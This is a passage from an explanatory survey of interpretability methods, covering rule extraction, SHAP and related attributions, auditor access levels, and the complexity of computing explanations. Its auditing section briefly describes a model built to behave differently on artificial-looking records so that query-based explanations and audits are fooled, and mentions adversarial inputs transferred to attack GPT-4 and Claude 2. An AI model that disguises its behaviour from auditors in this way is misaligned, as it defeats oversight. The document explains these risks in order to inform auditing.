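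On promoters, TREPAN's tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%), which is possible because the tree was sometimes right where the network was wrong. With only two possible answers, the figures imply that the tree alone was right in just under 6% of cases and the network alone in just under 9%. Someone looking for promoters would welcome the first group of disagreements, but someone trying to understand the network would count both groups as errors.

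TREPAN's trees contained fewer tests than C4.5's on all four datasets, but the tests were more complicated. If every condition inside an m-of-n test is counted, TREPAN's heart disease tree had 20.8 conditions against 17.5 for C4.5, and its promoter tree had 23.8 against 11.2. TREPAN kept a clear advantage only on protein coding, with 36 conditions against 155. Craven and Shavlik used these counts because comprehensibility is hard to measure directly. They did not test whether people found the trees easier to understand.

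### TREPAN on the five properties

TREPAN's expressive power is limited to decision trees with m-of-n tests, which people could rewrite as longer lists of if-then rules. It has no translucency in Molnar's sense because it only queries the network, though it needs the training data to generate those queries.

TREPAN is portable in both the old sense and the newer, broader one. It requires no particular network architecture or training method. Well before the definition changed, Craven and Shavlik also suggested using it on other opaque models, such as classifiers that compare each new case with the most similar known ones.

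They say that TREPAN scales well to large networks and to data with many features, but they report no running times. To build a tree with 15 tests, the program must consider at least 15,000 examples, counting an example each time it is used, and make further queries to decide where to stop. This is quick if the network is small, but takes longer if the model is slow to answer each query.

TREPAN's fidelity ranged from 85.7% on the promoters dataset to 95.9% on the voting dataset, with the same program and settings. A user with a new dataset could not infer the new tree's fidelity to its network from these figures and would have to measure it.

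## Must a method look inside the model, and does that limit where it can be used?

A method that explains a model without looking inside it can be used on any model that accepts queries. Methods that look inside have more information but only work on models that have the parts they examine. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* describes this as a trade-off between translucency, how much a method looks inside the model, and portability, the range of models it works on. The trade-off is steep for some methods but slight for those that use internals common to nearly all neural networks.

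In *Methodology for Knowledge Extraction from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, Bondarenko and Aleksejeva (2018) score methods for portability, giving 1 to methods that take a network apart, 3 to methods that only query it, and 2 to methods that combine the two. They based the scores on their reading of the literature, not on an experiment.

### Extracting rules from one unit

The 1995 taxonomy calls these three grades decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic. The simplest decompositional method, SUBSET, analyzes one unit at a time, treating it as a switch that turns on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. SUBSET searches for sets of inputs that are enough to turn the unit on, whatever the other inputs do.

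Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate another method with a unit that also suits SUBSET. It has seven yes/no inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. After similar weights have been averaged, A, C and F have a weight of 6.1 each, and B, D, E and G have 1.1 each. SUBSET would proceed as follows:

1. It tries single inputs. None is enough, since the largest weight is 6.1.
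2. It tries the 21 pairs. A with C, A with F, and C with F each total 12.2, which is enough. No other pair totals more than 7.2.
3. It tries larger sets. Any set with two of A, C and F is enough. A set with only one of them never is, since even with all four small weights it totals 10.5.
4. It deletes every set that contains a smaller sufficient one. Of the 128 possible sets, 64 are sufficient, and only the three pairs remain.

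The result is three rules, such as "if A and C are on, the unit is on". A person could merge them into a single rule that at least two of A, C and F must be on.

Negative weights complicate the search, because an input that is on can then keep the unit off. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) gives an example in which B, C and D have equal positive weights and E has a negative weight of the same size. SUBSET finds five rules and deletes one as redundant. Together, the other four require at least three of these conditions to hold: B is on, C is on, D is on, and E is off.

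Next, the method substitutes the rules for the hidden units into the rules for the output. If the output unit turns on whenever the seven-input unit does, then "if A and C are on, the output is 1" becomes a rule for the whole network.

SUBSET assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, but many current networks use units like those in the four-feature example, which can return any number from 0 upwards. The number of sets of inputs doubles with each extra input, so a unit with 30 inputs has more than a billion sets. Practical versions therefore limit the search. Towell and Shavlik's version produced about 300 rules for each of two DNA tasks. On new examples the rules made significantly more errors than the networks, so they cannot have reproduced the networks exactly, even though the program could read every weight.

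Towell and Shavlik's own method, which groups similar weights before it looks for rules, did better on both tasks. But it needs a network whose starting weights come from rules written by people. Towell and Shavlik say that "randomly-configured networks violate its assumptions". Engineers normally start training from random weights, so the method can't explain most neural networks or other kinds of model.

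### Extracting rules by query

Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, learn only from a model's outputs. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) describes a simpler one for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. It runs the model on a held-back part of the data and learns a tree or rules from the outputs. Unlike TREPAN, it creates no new inputs. The procedure does not depend on the classifier being a support vector machine.

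Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* outlines one called DEDEC, which uses a network's input weights to rank features by importance. DEDEC then selects groups of cases with important features and gives them to an ordinary rule-learning program. The weights help narrow the search, but the rules describe how inputs relate to outputs, not what each unit does.

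### Five levels of access

Early researchers usually had access to the whole network, so they could choose how translucent a method should be. Today that often depends on how much access the model's owner gives. The example of the refused loan applicant, from the discussion of NIST, shows what each level of access adds. The bank lends if it estimates the probability of repayment at 80% or more, and its estimate for this applicant was 50%.

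Someone who sees only the bank's decisions might try removing the applicant's late payment and then, separately, the debts. The bank still refuses the applicant each time, so neither seems to matter. Someone who sees the output probabilities can tell that both do, because removing the late payment raises the probability to 67% and removing the debts raises it to 69%. Removing both raises it to 82%, which is enough to change the decision, so a person who saw only decisions could still find out that the two matter together, but would have to try removing both at once.

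Gradients show how fast the output changes with each feature at the applicant's present values. At these rates, an extra year of credit history adds 7.5 percentage points to the output, and an extra percentage point of debt takes off half a point. People can estimate gradients from queries by changing each feature slightly, but a photograph would need a separate query for every pixel. With access to the model's internals, software can compute all the gradients together.

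Weights and activations (the numbers that units return for a particular input) show how the model calculates its output. For the bank's small model, the calculation is a formula with three coefficients. Access to the training data provides a different kind of information. It could show that the bank had few past borrowers with short credit histories, but not what the model learned from them. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same data can produce many different models, which is another case of the Rashomon effect.

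Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use a coarser scale. Black-box access means querying the model and seeing its outputs, and grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). They call access to training data, source code, documentation and internal test results "outside-the-box".

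### What five common methods read

LIME and Kernel SHAP need no access to the model beyond querying it. They usually use its predicted probabilities, because yes-or-no outputs give them little to fit. Kernel SHAP also needs a sample of ordinary inputs to supply values for the features it treats as unknown.

Integrated Gradients reads gradients. It starts from a baseline *b*, such as a black image or a record of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the input *x*. Each feature's score is the distance it moved multiplied by its average gradient on the way:

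score of feature *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × (average gradient for *i* between *b* and *x*)

In the three-unit network that computes the four-feature example, A2 and A3 rise together as the input moves from a baseline of all zeros to all ones. The units that detect a mismatch between them therefore stay at 0, and the output rises at the same rate as A1, so A1 scores 1 and the other features score 0. SHAP also credited A2 and A3 because it compares the input with the average case instead of a record of zeros.

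Grad-CAM uses both gradients and activations. People usually apply it to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps from one of the last layers and weights each by how strongly, on average, it raises the score for the chosen label. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to 0, which gives a coarse heatmap.

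TreeSHAP calculates SHAP scores exactly by reading every test in a decision tree and the value at the end of every branch. It also works on sums of trees, such as those XGBoost builds. One version calculates the scores that Kernel SHAP would reach with enough queries, provided both use the same sample of ordinary inputs.

| Method | What it reads from the model | Models it runs on | Can it tell apart two models with the same outputs? |
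|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs, usually probabilities | Any that accept queries | No |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs, usually probabilities | Any that accept queries | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Those with useful gradients, including most neural networks | Only if they differ at inputs between the real ones |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations | Mainly convolutional networks | Yes, if their internal maps differ |
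| TreeSHAP | Tests, branches and end values | Trees and sums of trees | Not in the version that uses a sample of inputs |
| SUBSET | Weights and thresholds | Networks of on/off units | Yes, if their units differ |

The last column shows that a method can need access to a model's internals without describing them. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, but these depend only on how outputs change with inputs, so two networks built differently would get the same scores if they computed the same function. TreeSHAP reads a tree's structure mainly to save computation. Of the methods in the table, only Grad-CAM and SUBSET produce explanations that include the model's internal parts.

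### How far the trade-off holds

A method that needs only queries can, almost by definition, be used on any model that answers them. A method that looks inside can be used only on models with the parts it reads, so the strength of the trade-off depends on how common those parts are. TreeSHAP is limited to tree-based models because it reads the branches of trees. Gradient methods work on nearly all neural networks, whatever their architecture, because engineers use gradients to train them. Integrated Gradients would therefore be highly portable by the 1995 definition, which counted network architectures.

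Integrated Gradients is less portable by the later definition, which counts all kinds of model. A decision tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients would give every feature a score of 0. The method's portability also depends on who is using it, because a company can run it on its own language model but an outsider who can only send that model questions cannot.

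A method is portable in this formal sense if it runs and returns a result. Whether the result still means something matters more to a user, and one could call this practical portability. The standard definitions don't cover it because they are based on the kinds of model a method works with, not the kinds of data. LIME formally works with any model, but somebody has to decide what removing a feature means for each kind of input. For a text, it can delete words. For a photograph, it needs a way to divide the picture into patches and something to replace a missing patch. Cen and Alur similarly point out that in a query-based audit, an auditor can reuse a test after a developer changes the model's architecture, but only while the types of input and output stay the same.

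A method can be portable and still produce explanations that are hard to understand, as an example from Diederich shows. The query-based procedure for support vector machines was applied to classifiers of 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf, with the frequencies of single words as features. The rule-learning program could not handle so many features efficiently, so it used only the first 200. For one topic, its rules agreed with the classifier on 95% of the articles it learned from. But one rule classified an article as not about the topic if eleven word stems, including "oil", "jordan", "long" and "hous", were each below a certain frequency. Diederich concludes that such rules are hard to understand because they take words out of context. The procedure could also run on photographs, but a rule might then test the brightness of a few dozen separate pixels.

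### What query-only methods miss

Most query-only methods make up inputs, and some of these may be unrealistic, as with TREPAN. To estimate the model's output without an applicant's age, Kernel SHAP substitutes other people's ages, regardless of the applicant's other details. The resulting outputs are the model's own, but it may behave oddly on unrealistic inputs because engineers never trained or tested it on them.

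Casper and colleagues warn that a model's owner can exploit query-based explanations to disguise harmful decisions. For instance, a lender could build a model that refuses applicants based on their postcode when a record looks genuine, but uses only income when a record looks artificial. LIME learns mostly from altered copies of a record, which can look artificial, so it might report income as the reason for a refusal. An auditor with the weights could at least search for the part of the model that tells the two kinds of record apart.

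A method with access to the model's internals can still rely on made-up inputs. Integrated Gradients, for example, evaluates the four-feature network at a point between the baseline and the input where A1 is 0.5, although A1 can only be 0 or 1. A method that reads weights or branches directly, such as SUBSET, can avoid made-up inputs, but a query-only method has to use either those or recorded cases.

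Queries also can't show which of several mechanisms a model uses if all of them give the same outputs. For yes/no features, the formula A1 × (1 − (A2 − A3)²) matches the three-unit network in every case, so no set of queries would reveal which of the two a company had installed. This makes no difference to an applicant, because both always give the same decision, but it matters to an engineer who wants to repair the model and to anyone who can't test every input. With 30 yes/no features there are over a billion possible inputs, so two models could agree on every case an auditor tries and disagree on others.

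### Do outside auditors need more than queries?

An audit is a systematic check of a system against set criteria, such as a law or the developer's own claims. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems had mainly been able to query them. They argue that querying alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

Queries can show that a model has a fault, but a limited number generally can't prove that it has none. (The four-feature model is an exception, since sixteen queries cover every possible input.) With queries alone, auditors who want to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics can only collect examples. With access to its activations, they could train a classifier to detect whether a user had revealed a political leaning. The classifier's failure would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't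 adapt to the user's politics, although a better classifier might still succeed.

Auditors with access to a model's gradients can search directly for inputs that make it fail. Those without access often have to build such inputs on an open model and hope they work on the closed one. In 2023, this method produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. If a company puts filters around its model, queries test the model and filters together, so they can't show how the model would behave if a filter failed.

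Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access makes explanations of single decisions more reliable, partly because it allows gradient methods. For gradients alone, this is their weakest point, since a method such as Integrated Gradients still describes only how outputs respond to inputs. The case is stronger for activations and weights, because an auditor can use them to see what happens between input and output.

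Cen and Alur defend query access as the minimum an auditor should have. They compare it to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights could also inspect every part. Queries give evidence about the system people will use, which training data and design documents alone can't provide. They are also cheaper, need less technical skill and let regulators apply one test to many companies' systems. Some rules require even less access. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and these must use records of past candidates unless there are too few. An auditor who has only records can compare how often the tool selected men and women, but can't find out how it would have scored the same candidate with a different work history.

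Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what developers intended or whether they worked carefully. Around 2017, a formula that Facebook used to rank posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread more emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the formula earlier might have made the company justify it. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice.

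The two papers therefore disagree less than their arguments might suggest. Both hold that queries are necessary but sometimes not enough. Casper and colleagues want more access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur would first define the audit as a statistical test, choosing a claim to presume true and an acceptable error rate. They would then work out what evidence the test needs, and so what further access it requires.

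Developers may limit access to a model's internals to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, or because stolen weights could help people misuse a dangerous model. The law sometimes supports them. California's privacy act, for example, doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in its risk assessments. Casper and colleagues add that developers may also want to avoid exposing poor performance or careless management, which could lead to lawsuits. They report that Google, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed without evidence that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code.

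Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce the risk of leaks without restricting auditors to queries. A company could let auditors run their own analyses on its servers, using gradients and activations without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, and sign contracts that penalise disclosure. The first arrangement is not yet a complete solution, because some internal numbers would let a person reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues describe designing a system that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

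How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim in dispute. An auditor can check the bank's statement about six years of credit history with one query. If the bank says its model never uses postcodes, the auditor would need either an enormous number of queries or a look at the model itself. If the bank says it chose its features with care, only its records and staff can provide the evidence.

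## What can an explanation express, and what does it cost to compute?

Finding out how features act together usually takes more computation than examining each one alone, so a method's expressive power (what it can describe) is linked to its algorithmic complexity (how much computation it needs). The amount of computation also depends on the model. Software can compute exact SHAP scores quickly for a decision tree, but no known algorithm does so for neural networks in general.

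### What each form can state briefly

If-then rules can express any function of yes/no features, given enough rules. The forms differ mainly in how long the statement gets. The four-feature model returns 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, which takes two if-then rules, one for when A2 and A3 are both 0 and one for when they are both 1. But "at least five of these ten conditions hold" takes 252 if-then rules, one for each group of five. A single *m*-of-*n* rule can express the same condition in one line, but it treats its conditions as interchangeable, so it can't express that A2 equals A3.

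Decision trees are an inefficient way to express several separate reasons for the same result. Suppose a bank has ten pairs of warning signs, such as a missed payment and large debts, and refuses anyone who shows both signs in at least one pair. Ten rules can express this policy, but a tree needs more than 1,000 endpoints because it has to repeat the tests for the same pair on many branches.

Finite state machines suit sequences. A machine with two states can report whether a borrower has missed an odd number of payments in a record of any length, while a tree covering ten months would need 1,024 endpoints. But no finite state machine can determine, for records of every length, whether late payments outnumber early ones, because it would need a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts. A machine extracted from a network can also look random when the network is not.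 As Jacobsson explains, extraction merges many of the network's internal states into one machine state. If two of the merged states lead to different machine states, the machine can't show which will come next.

A weighted sum can combine many small influences in one line, as the bank's credit formula does, but it can't represent how one feature's effect depends on another. For the four-feature model, the weighted sum with the lowest squared error over all cases is 0.5 × A1, which leaves out A2 and A3.

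Examples leave the reader to work out the rule. Someone who has seen the model's output for six of its eight cases still can't tell which of four functions it computes. Prose can state the whole rule in a few words, such as "A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3", but it can also be too vague to test. If a bank writes that an applicant has "too little credit history", someone must turn this into a number of years before checking it against the model.

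### Removing one feature at a time

What a feature attribution can express depends partly on how the method calculates its scores. EXPLAIN, which Robnik-Šikonja describes, hides one feature at a time and measures how much the output changes:

score of feature *i* = output − average output when feature *i* is unknown

EXPLAIN hides a feature by running the model with each of the feature's possible values and weighting the results by how common those values are. For a numerical feature such as income, it divides the range into intervals and uses the midpoint of each.

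Suppose each feature of the four-feature model is independently and equally likely to be 0 or 1. When A1 is 1, A2 is 0 and A3 is 0, the output is 1. If A1 were unknown, the output would be 1 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 0.5, so A1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A4 scores 0, while A2 and A3 each score 0.5 by the same calculation, because changing either one alone would make them unequal.

These scores identify the right features, but they add up to 1.5, while the output is only 0.75 above the model's average of 0.25. The sum is too high because EXPLAIN credits each of the three features with a change that required all three.

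It does worse when A1 is 0, A2 is 0 and A3 is 1. The output is 0 for two separate reasons: A1 is 0, and A2 differs from A3. Changing any one feature removes only one of these reasons, so the output stays 0 and every feature scores 0. If an output of 0 meant a refused loan, the explanation given to an applicant with two disqualifying faults would suggest that neither fault mattered.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the expression "1 OR 1" to illustrate the problem with methods that hide one entry at a time. The value stays 1 when either entry is hidden, so these methods treat both as irrelevant, even though either alone is enough to make the value 1.

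### Averaging over every subset

Their solution, a method called IME, considers every subset of features that might be known. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when only the features in the set *S* are known. With *n* features in all, feature *i* scores

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The term in the first brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula gives the same result as revealing the features in every possible order and averaging the changes, which is how SHAP defines its scores.

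This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings. It is the only division that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the whole amount, which here is the gap between the output and the average output.
- Features that always have the same effect get the same score.
- A feature that never has an effect scores 0.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

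The averages below are for the input on which EXPLAIN failed (A1 = 0, A2 = 0, A3 = 1). They leave out A4 because it never has an effect.

| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| A1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1/4 |
| A3 | 1/4 |
| A1 and A2 | 0 |
| A1 and A3 | 0 |
| A2 and A3 | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. A1's score therefore has four terms, for the sets "none", "A2", "A3" and "A2 and A3":

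φ₁ = 1/3 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = −1/6

For A2, the sets are "none", "A1", "A3" and "A1 and A3":

φ₂ = 1/3 × (1/4 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = −1/24

A3 also scores −1/24, by the same reasoning. The scores add up to −1/4, which is the output of 0 minus the average of 1/4. A1's score is four times as large as either of the others because A1 = 0 determines the output alone, whereas A2 and A3 determine it only together.

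### The rule that the numbers leave out

Neither method's scores state that A2 has to equal A3. A quite different model could even produce the same Shapley values. Consider this weighted sum:

output = 1/12 + A1/3 + A2/12 − A3/12

The weighted sum also averages 1/4 and returns 0 for A1 = 0, A2 = 0, A3 = 1. In a weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so A1 scores 1/3 × (0 − 1/2) = −1/6, and A2 and A3 score −1/24 each. The two explanations are identical, but changing A1 to 1 would raise the weighted sum to 1/3 and leave the four-feature model at 0, so a reader can't tell from the scores alone whether the change would raise a model's output.

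Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive their scores from a longer list of numbers that does differ between the two models. They first assign every subset of features an interaction, which is the part of the change in output that no smaller subset accounts for. For the four-feature model and this input, the interaction is −1/4 for A1 alone and −1/4 for the pair A2 and A3. Since the output can fall by only 1/4 in total, the interaction of all three features is +1/4. All other interactions are 0.

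The Shapley value then divides each interaction equally among the features in it. A1 gets −1/4 + 1/12 = −1/6, and A2 gets −1/8 + 1/12 = −1/24. For the weighted sum, only the three single features would have nonzero interactions.

The list of interactions therefore shows that A2 and A3 act as a pair, which the individual scores don't show. But the list has an entry for every subset of features, so it is too long to read when a model has many features. Even in this example, a reader would see that the pair mattered for this input but wouldn't learn that the rule tests whether A2 and A3 are equal.

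### The price of exact scores

EXPLAIN needs *n* + 1 evaluations to explain one output of a model with *n* yes/no features: one for the original input and one for each changed feature. The exact Shapley calculation can need 2ⁿ because it uses every possible combination of feature values. For the four-feature model, EXPLAIN needs 5 evaluations, while the exact Shapley calculation can need 16. With 60 features, EXPLAIN needs 61, but evaluating every combination would take more than 36,000 years at a million evaluations a second.

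Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid this by sampling. To estimate one feature's score, their program repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random order of the features and a random input.
2. For every feature that comes earlier in the order than the one being scored, replace the random value with the value from the input being explained.
3. Run the model twice, once with the scored feature at its real value and once at its random value, and record the difference in output.

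The average of these differences approaches the Shapley value as the number of samples grows. The number needed depends on how much the differences vary:

samples = *z*² × σ² / *e*²

Here *e* is the acceptable error, σ² is the variance of the differences, and *z* is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. If the output is a probability, σ² is at most 1. In that worst case, keeping the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 65,000 samples per feature. This number doesn't grow with the number of features, so the total number of samples rises in proportion to *n*. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

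Variances are usually much lower than 1. For A1 in the example, the difference is −1 in a sixth of samples and 0 in the rest, a variance of 0.14, so about 9,000 samples would be enough, though sampling is unnecessary with only eight cases to check. In experiments on synthetic datasets with few enough features to compute the exact scores for comparison, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error. Models that had learned little from their data needed the fewest samples, because their outputs hardly varied.

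Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time. The main exception was for a set of heart records with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider the method less suitable for models with several hundred features, and add that people would struggle to understand such a long explanation anyway.

The speed of the model matters as much as the number of features. Taking 10,000 samples for each of 20 features means running the model 400,000 times. At a thousandth of a second per run this takes about seven minutes, but at one second per run it takes more than four and a half days.

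### Why trees are fast

Software can compute exact scores for decision trees without going through every subset of features. An input reaches only one endpoint of a tree, so the tree's output can be written as a sum of parts, one for each endpoint. By the last of Shapley's conditions, a feature's score for the tree is the sum of its scores for those parts. Each part depends only on the features tested on the way to its endpoint, however many others the data contains.

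Two endpoints of the small tree return 1. For the input A1 = 0, A2 = 0, A3 = 1, their scores are:

| Endpoint | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = 1, A2 = 0, A3 = 0 | −1/12 | +1/24 | −1/12 |
| A1 = 1, A2 = 1, A3 = 1 | −1/12 | −1/12 | +1/24 |
| Whole tree | −1/6 | −1/24 | −1/24 |

The input matches the first endpoint only on A2, so A2 gets a positive score there. The totals are the same as before. For a sum of trees, software can add the scores of the separate trees.

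TreeSHAP uses this structure, but the scores it computes depend on what "unknown" means when features are related. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six records and two yes/no features. Three records have the second feature at 0, and in two of these the first feature is also 0. Given only that the second feature is 0, the chance that the first is 0 is therefore 2/3. An early published version of TreeSHAP instead uses 1/2, the share of all six records in which the first feature is 0. Its developers had presented it as computing the average given what is known, but in this example it does not.

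### Where exact SHAP is hard

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which can be harder than finding one. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP or #P, respectively. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any of these problems, but nobody has proved it.

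Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that when features are independent, computing SHAP scores and computing the model's average output are equally hard. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average. They also show how to recover the scores by computing the average several times with different probabilities for the features.

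The average is easy to compute for linear regression and for trees. It is #P-hard for logistic regression, the kind of model behind the bank's formula, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The proof uses the puzzle of dividing numbers into two groups with equal totals. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, one can build a logistic regression model with a yes/no feature for each number that returns almost exactly 1 when the chosen numbers total more than 3 and almost exactly 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible choices total more than 3, so the average output is about 3/8. If there were no equal split, the average would be about 4/8, because for every choice totaling more than 3, the numbers left over would total less than 3. The difference of 1/8 shows that there is one equal split, 3 against 1 + 2.

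An algorithm that computed the average quickly could therefore also count equal splits quickly, and counting them is #P-hard. Neural networks built from sigmoid units, which apply the same conversion, include logistic regression as a special case, so computing the average for them is at least as hard.

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing SHAP is NP-hard even for a model that simply returns one of its features, if the features depend on one another in a fairly simple way. Their result is for conditional SHAP, which averages an unknown feature over the inputs that match the known ones. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares this definition with two others. Interventional SHAP, which Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute, replaces an unknown feature with values from other inputs, whatever the known features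 are. Baseline SHAP replaces it with a fixed reference value.

| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees and sums of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for independent features, otherwise hard |
| Sets of trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid and recurrent neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

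If a bank's software adds up the outputs of 500 trees, exact scores for the total are easy to compute because the scores for each tree can be added together. Scores for the final yes-or-no decision can't be added up this way, and computing them is intractable in general.

The same applies to the bank's logistic formula. Its score *z*, before conversion into a probability, is a weighted sum. If the average applicant has six years of credit history, an applicant with one year loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points of *z* because of it, and the calculation is just as quick with a thousand features. But scores for the probability can be hard to compute. A bank can avoid this by explaining *z*, though its customers may find points of *z* harder to understand than percentages.

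### Which questions are hard for which models?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use such results to compare kinds of model. They call one kind more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question is in an easier complexity class for the first kind. The models they compare take yes/no features and return yes or no.

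| Question about one input | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will changing at most *k* features alter the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are some *k* feature values enough to guarantee the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Harder than NP-complete |
| Do these particular values guarantee the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | As hard as an NP-complete problem |
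| With these values fixed, how many inputs get the output "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

When the four-feature model has A1 = 0, A2 = 0 and A3 = 1, at least two feature values must change to alter its output. Fixing A1 = 0 alone guarantees that output. Half of the inputs with A1 = 1 get the output 1.

The first two questions are easy for a linear classifier because each feature raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount, so software can sort the features by the size of their effect and start with the largest. Counting is hard because it requires finding how many combinations of weights stay within a limit.

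Counting is easy with a tree because software can count the inputs that reach each endpoint and add up the results. Finding the shortest guarantee is hard. Anyone can read off the tests that led to an output, and those tests guarantee it, but some may be unnecessary. If the four-feature tree tested A2 before A1, the path would read "A2 is 0 and A1 is 0", although A1 = 0 is enough.

Every question is harder to answer for neural networks than for trees, and every question except counting is harder for neural networks than for linear classifiers. This agrees with the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable. Counting is easier for trees, while finding the shortest guarantee is easier for linear classifiers, so neither is easier overall. Barceló and colleagues also find that, if a standard but unproved assumption holds, finding the smallest change is harder for networks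 with 36 layers than for networks with 6, at least when the weights don't have too many digits.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this approach from single outputs to a model's overall behaviour. In this line of work, a model is interpretable if a computer can produce explanations of it efficiently. The definition doesn't refer to people, and by that standard a linear classifier with 5,000 features does very well on most of the questions, although Lipton used such a model as an example of one that nobody could work through. Barceló and colleagues present their results as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common opinion, and don't claim to have found the right definition. They accept that the result of the test depends on the questions chosen.

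### Searching for circuits

Explaining a network's inner workings also takes computation. A circuit is a part of a network, such as a set of units and connections, that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. To test a candidate circuit, they often fix the activity of everything outside it and check whether the output stays close to the full network's. They usually want the smallest circuit that passes, because smaller circuits are easier to understand.

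*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that "smallest" can have several meanings when applied to a circuit. Its example is a toy network of six components whose combined output always equals the second of its two inputs. One component produces that output by itself, so the smallest circuit has one component. But a search that removes one component at a time can stop at three, because removing any one of those three breaks the circuit, even though removing the right two together would not.

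Stronger guarantees take more checks. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) presents a method that finds a circuit with at least one indispensable component. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network with 1,000 components needs about ten. Ensuring that every component is individually indispensable can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the size, or around a million for the same network. Even then, the search could stop at the three-part circuit in the toy example. Each check can also be slow, especially if it has to prove that the circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs and not just on a sample.

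An approximate explanation isn't always easier to compute than an exact one. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) considers the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour with all the others switched off. Finding this set is PSPACE-hard, and such problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. Approximating the smallest set to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size is also PSPACE-hard.

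### What hardness means in practice

These worst-case results imply that, under the usual assumptions, no algorithm is fast for every model of a given kind, but they don't show that any particular model is difficult. The bank's formula, for example, has only three features, so computing exact scores requires only eight subsets, even for the probability. Barceló and colleagues call for finer analysis of what makes models hard to explain in practice.

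Rule extraction from recurrent networks can take far less computation than the worst case. One early method that Jacobsson describes divides each unit's range into equal intervals and treats each combination of intervals as a possible state of the extracted machine. Ten units with three intervals each give 59,049 combinations, and every further unit triples the number. The networks usually visited only a small fraction of these combinations, so the search often finished much sooner than a search of all of them would have.

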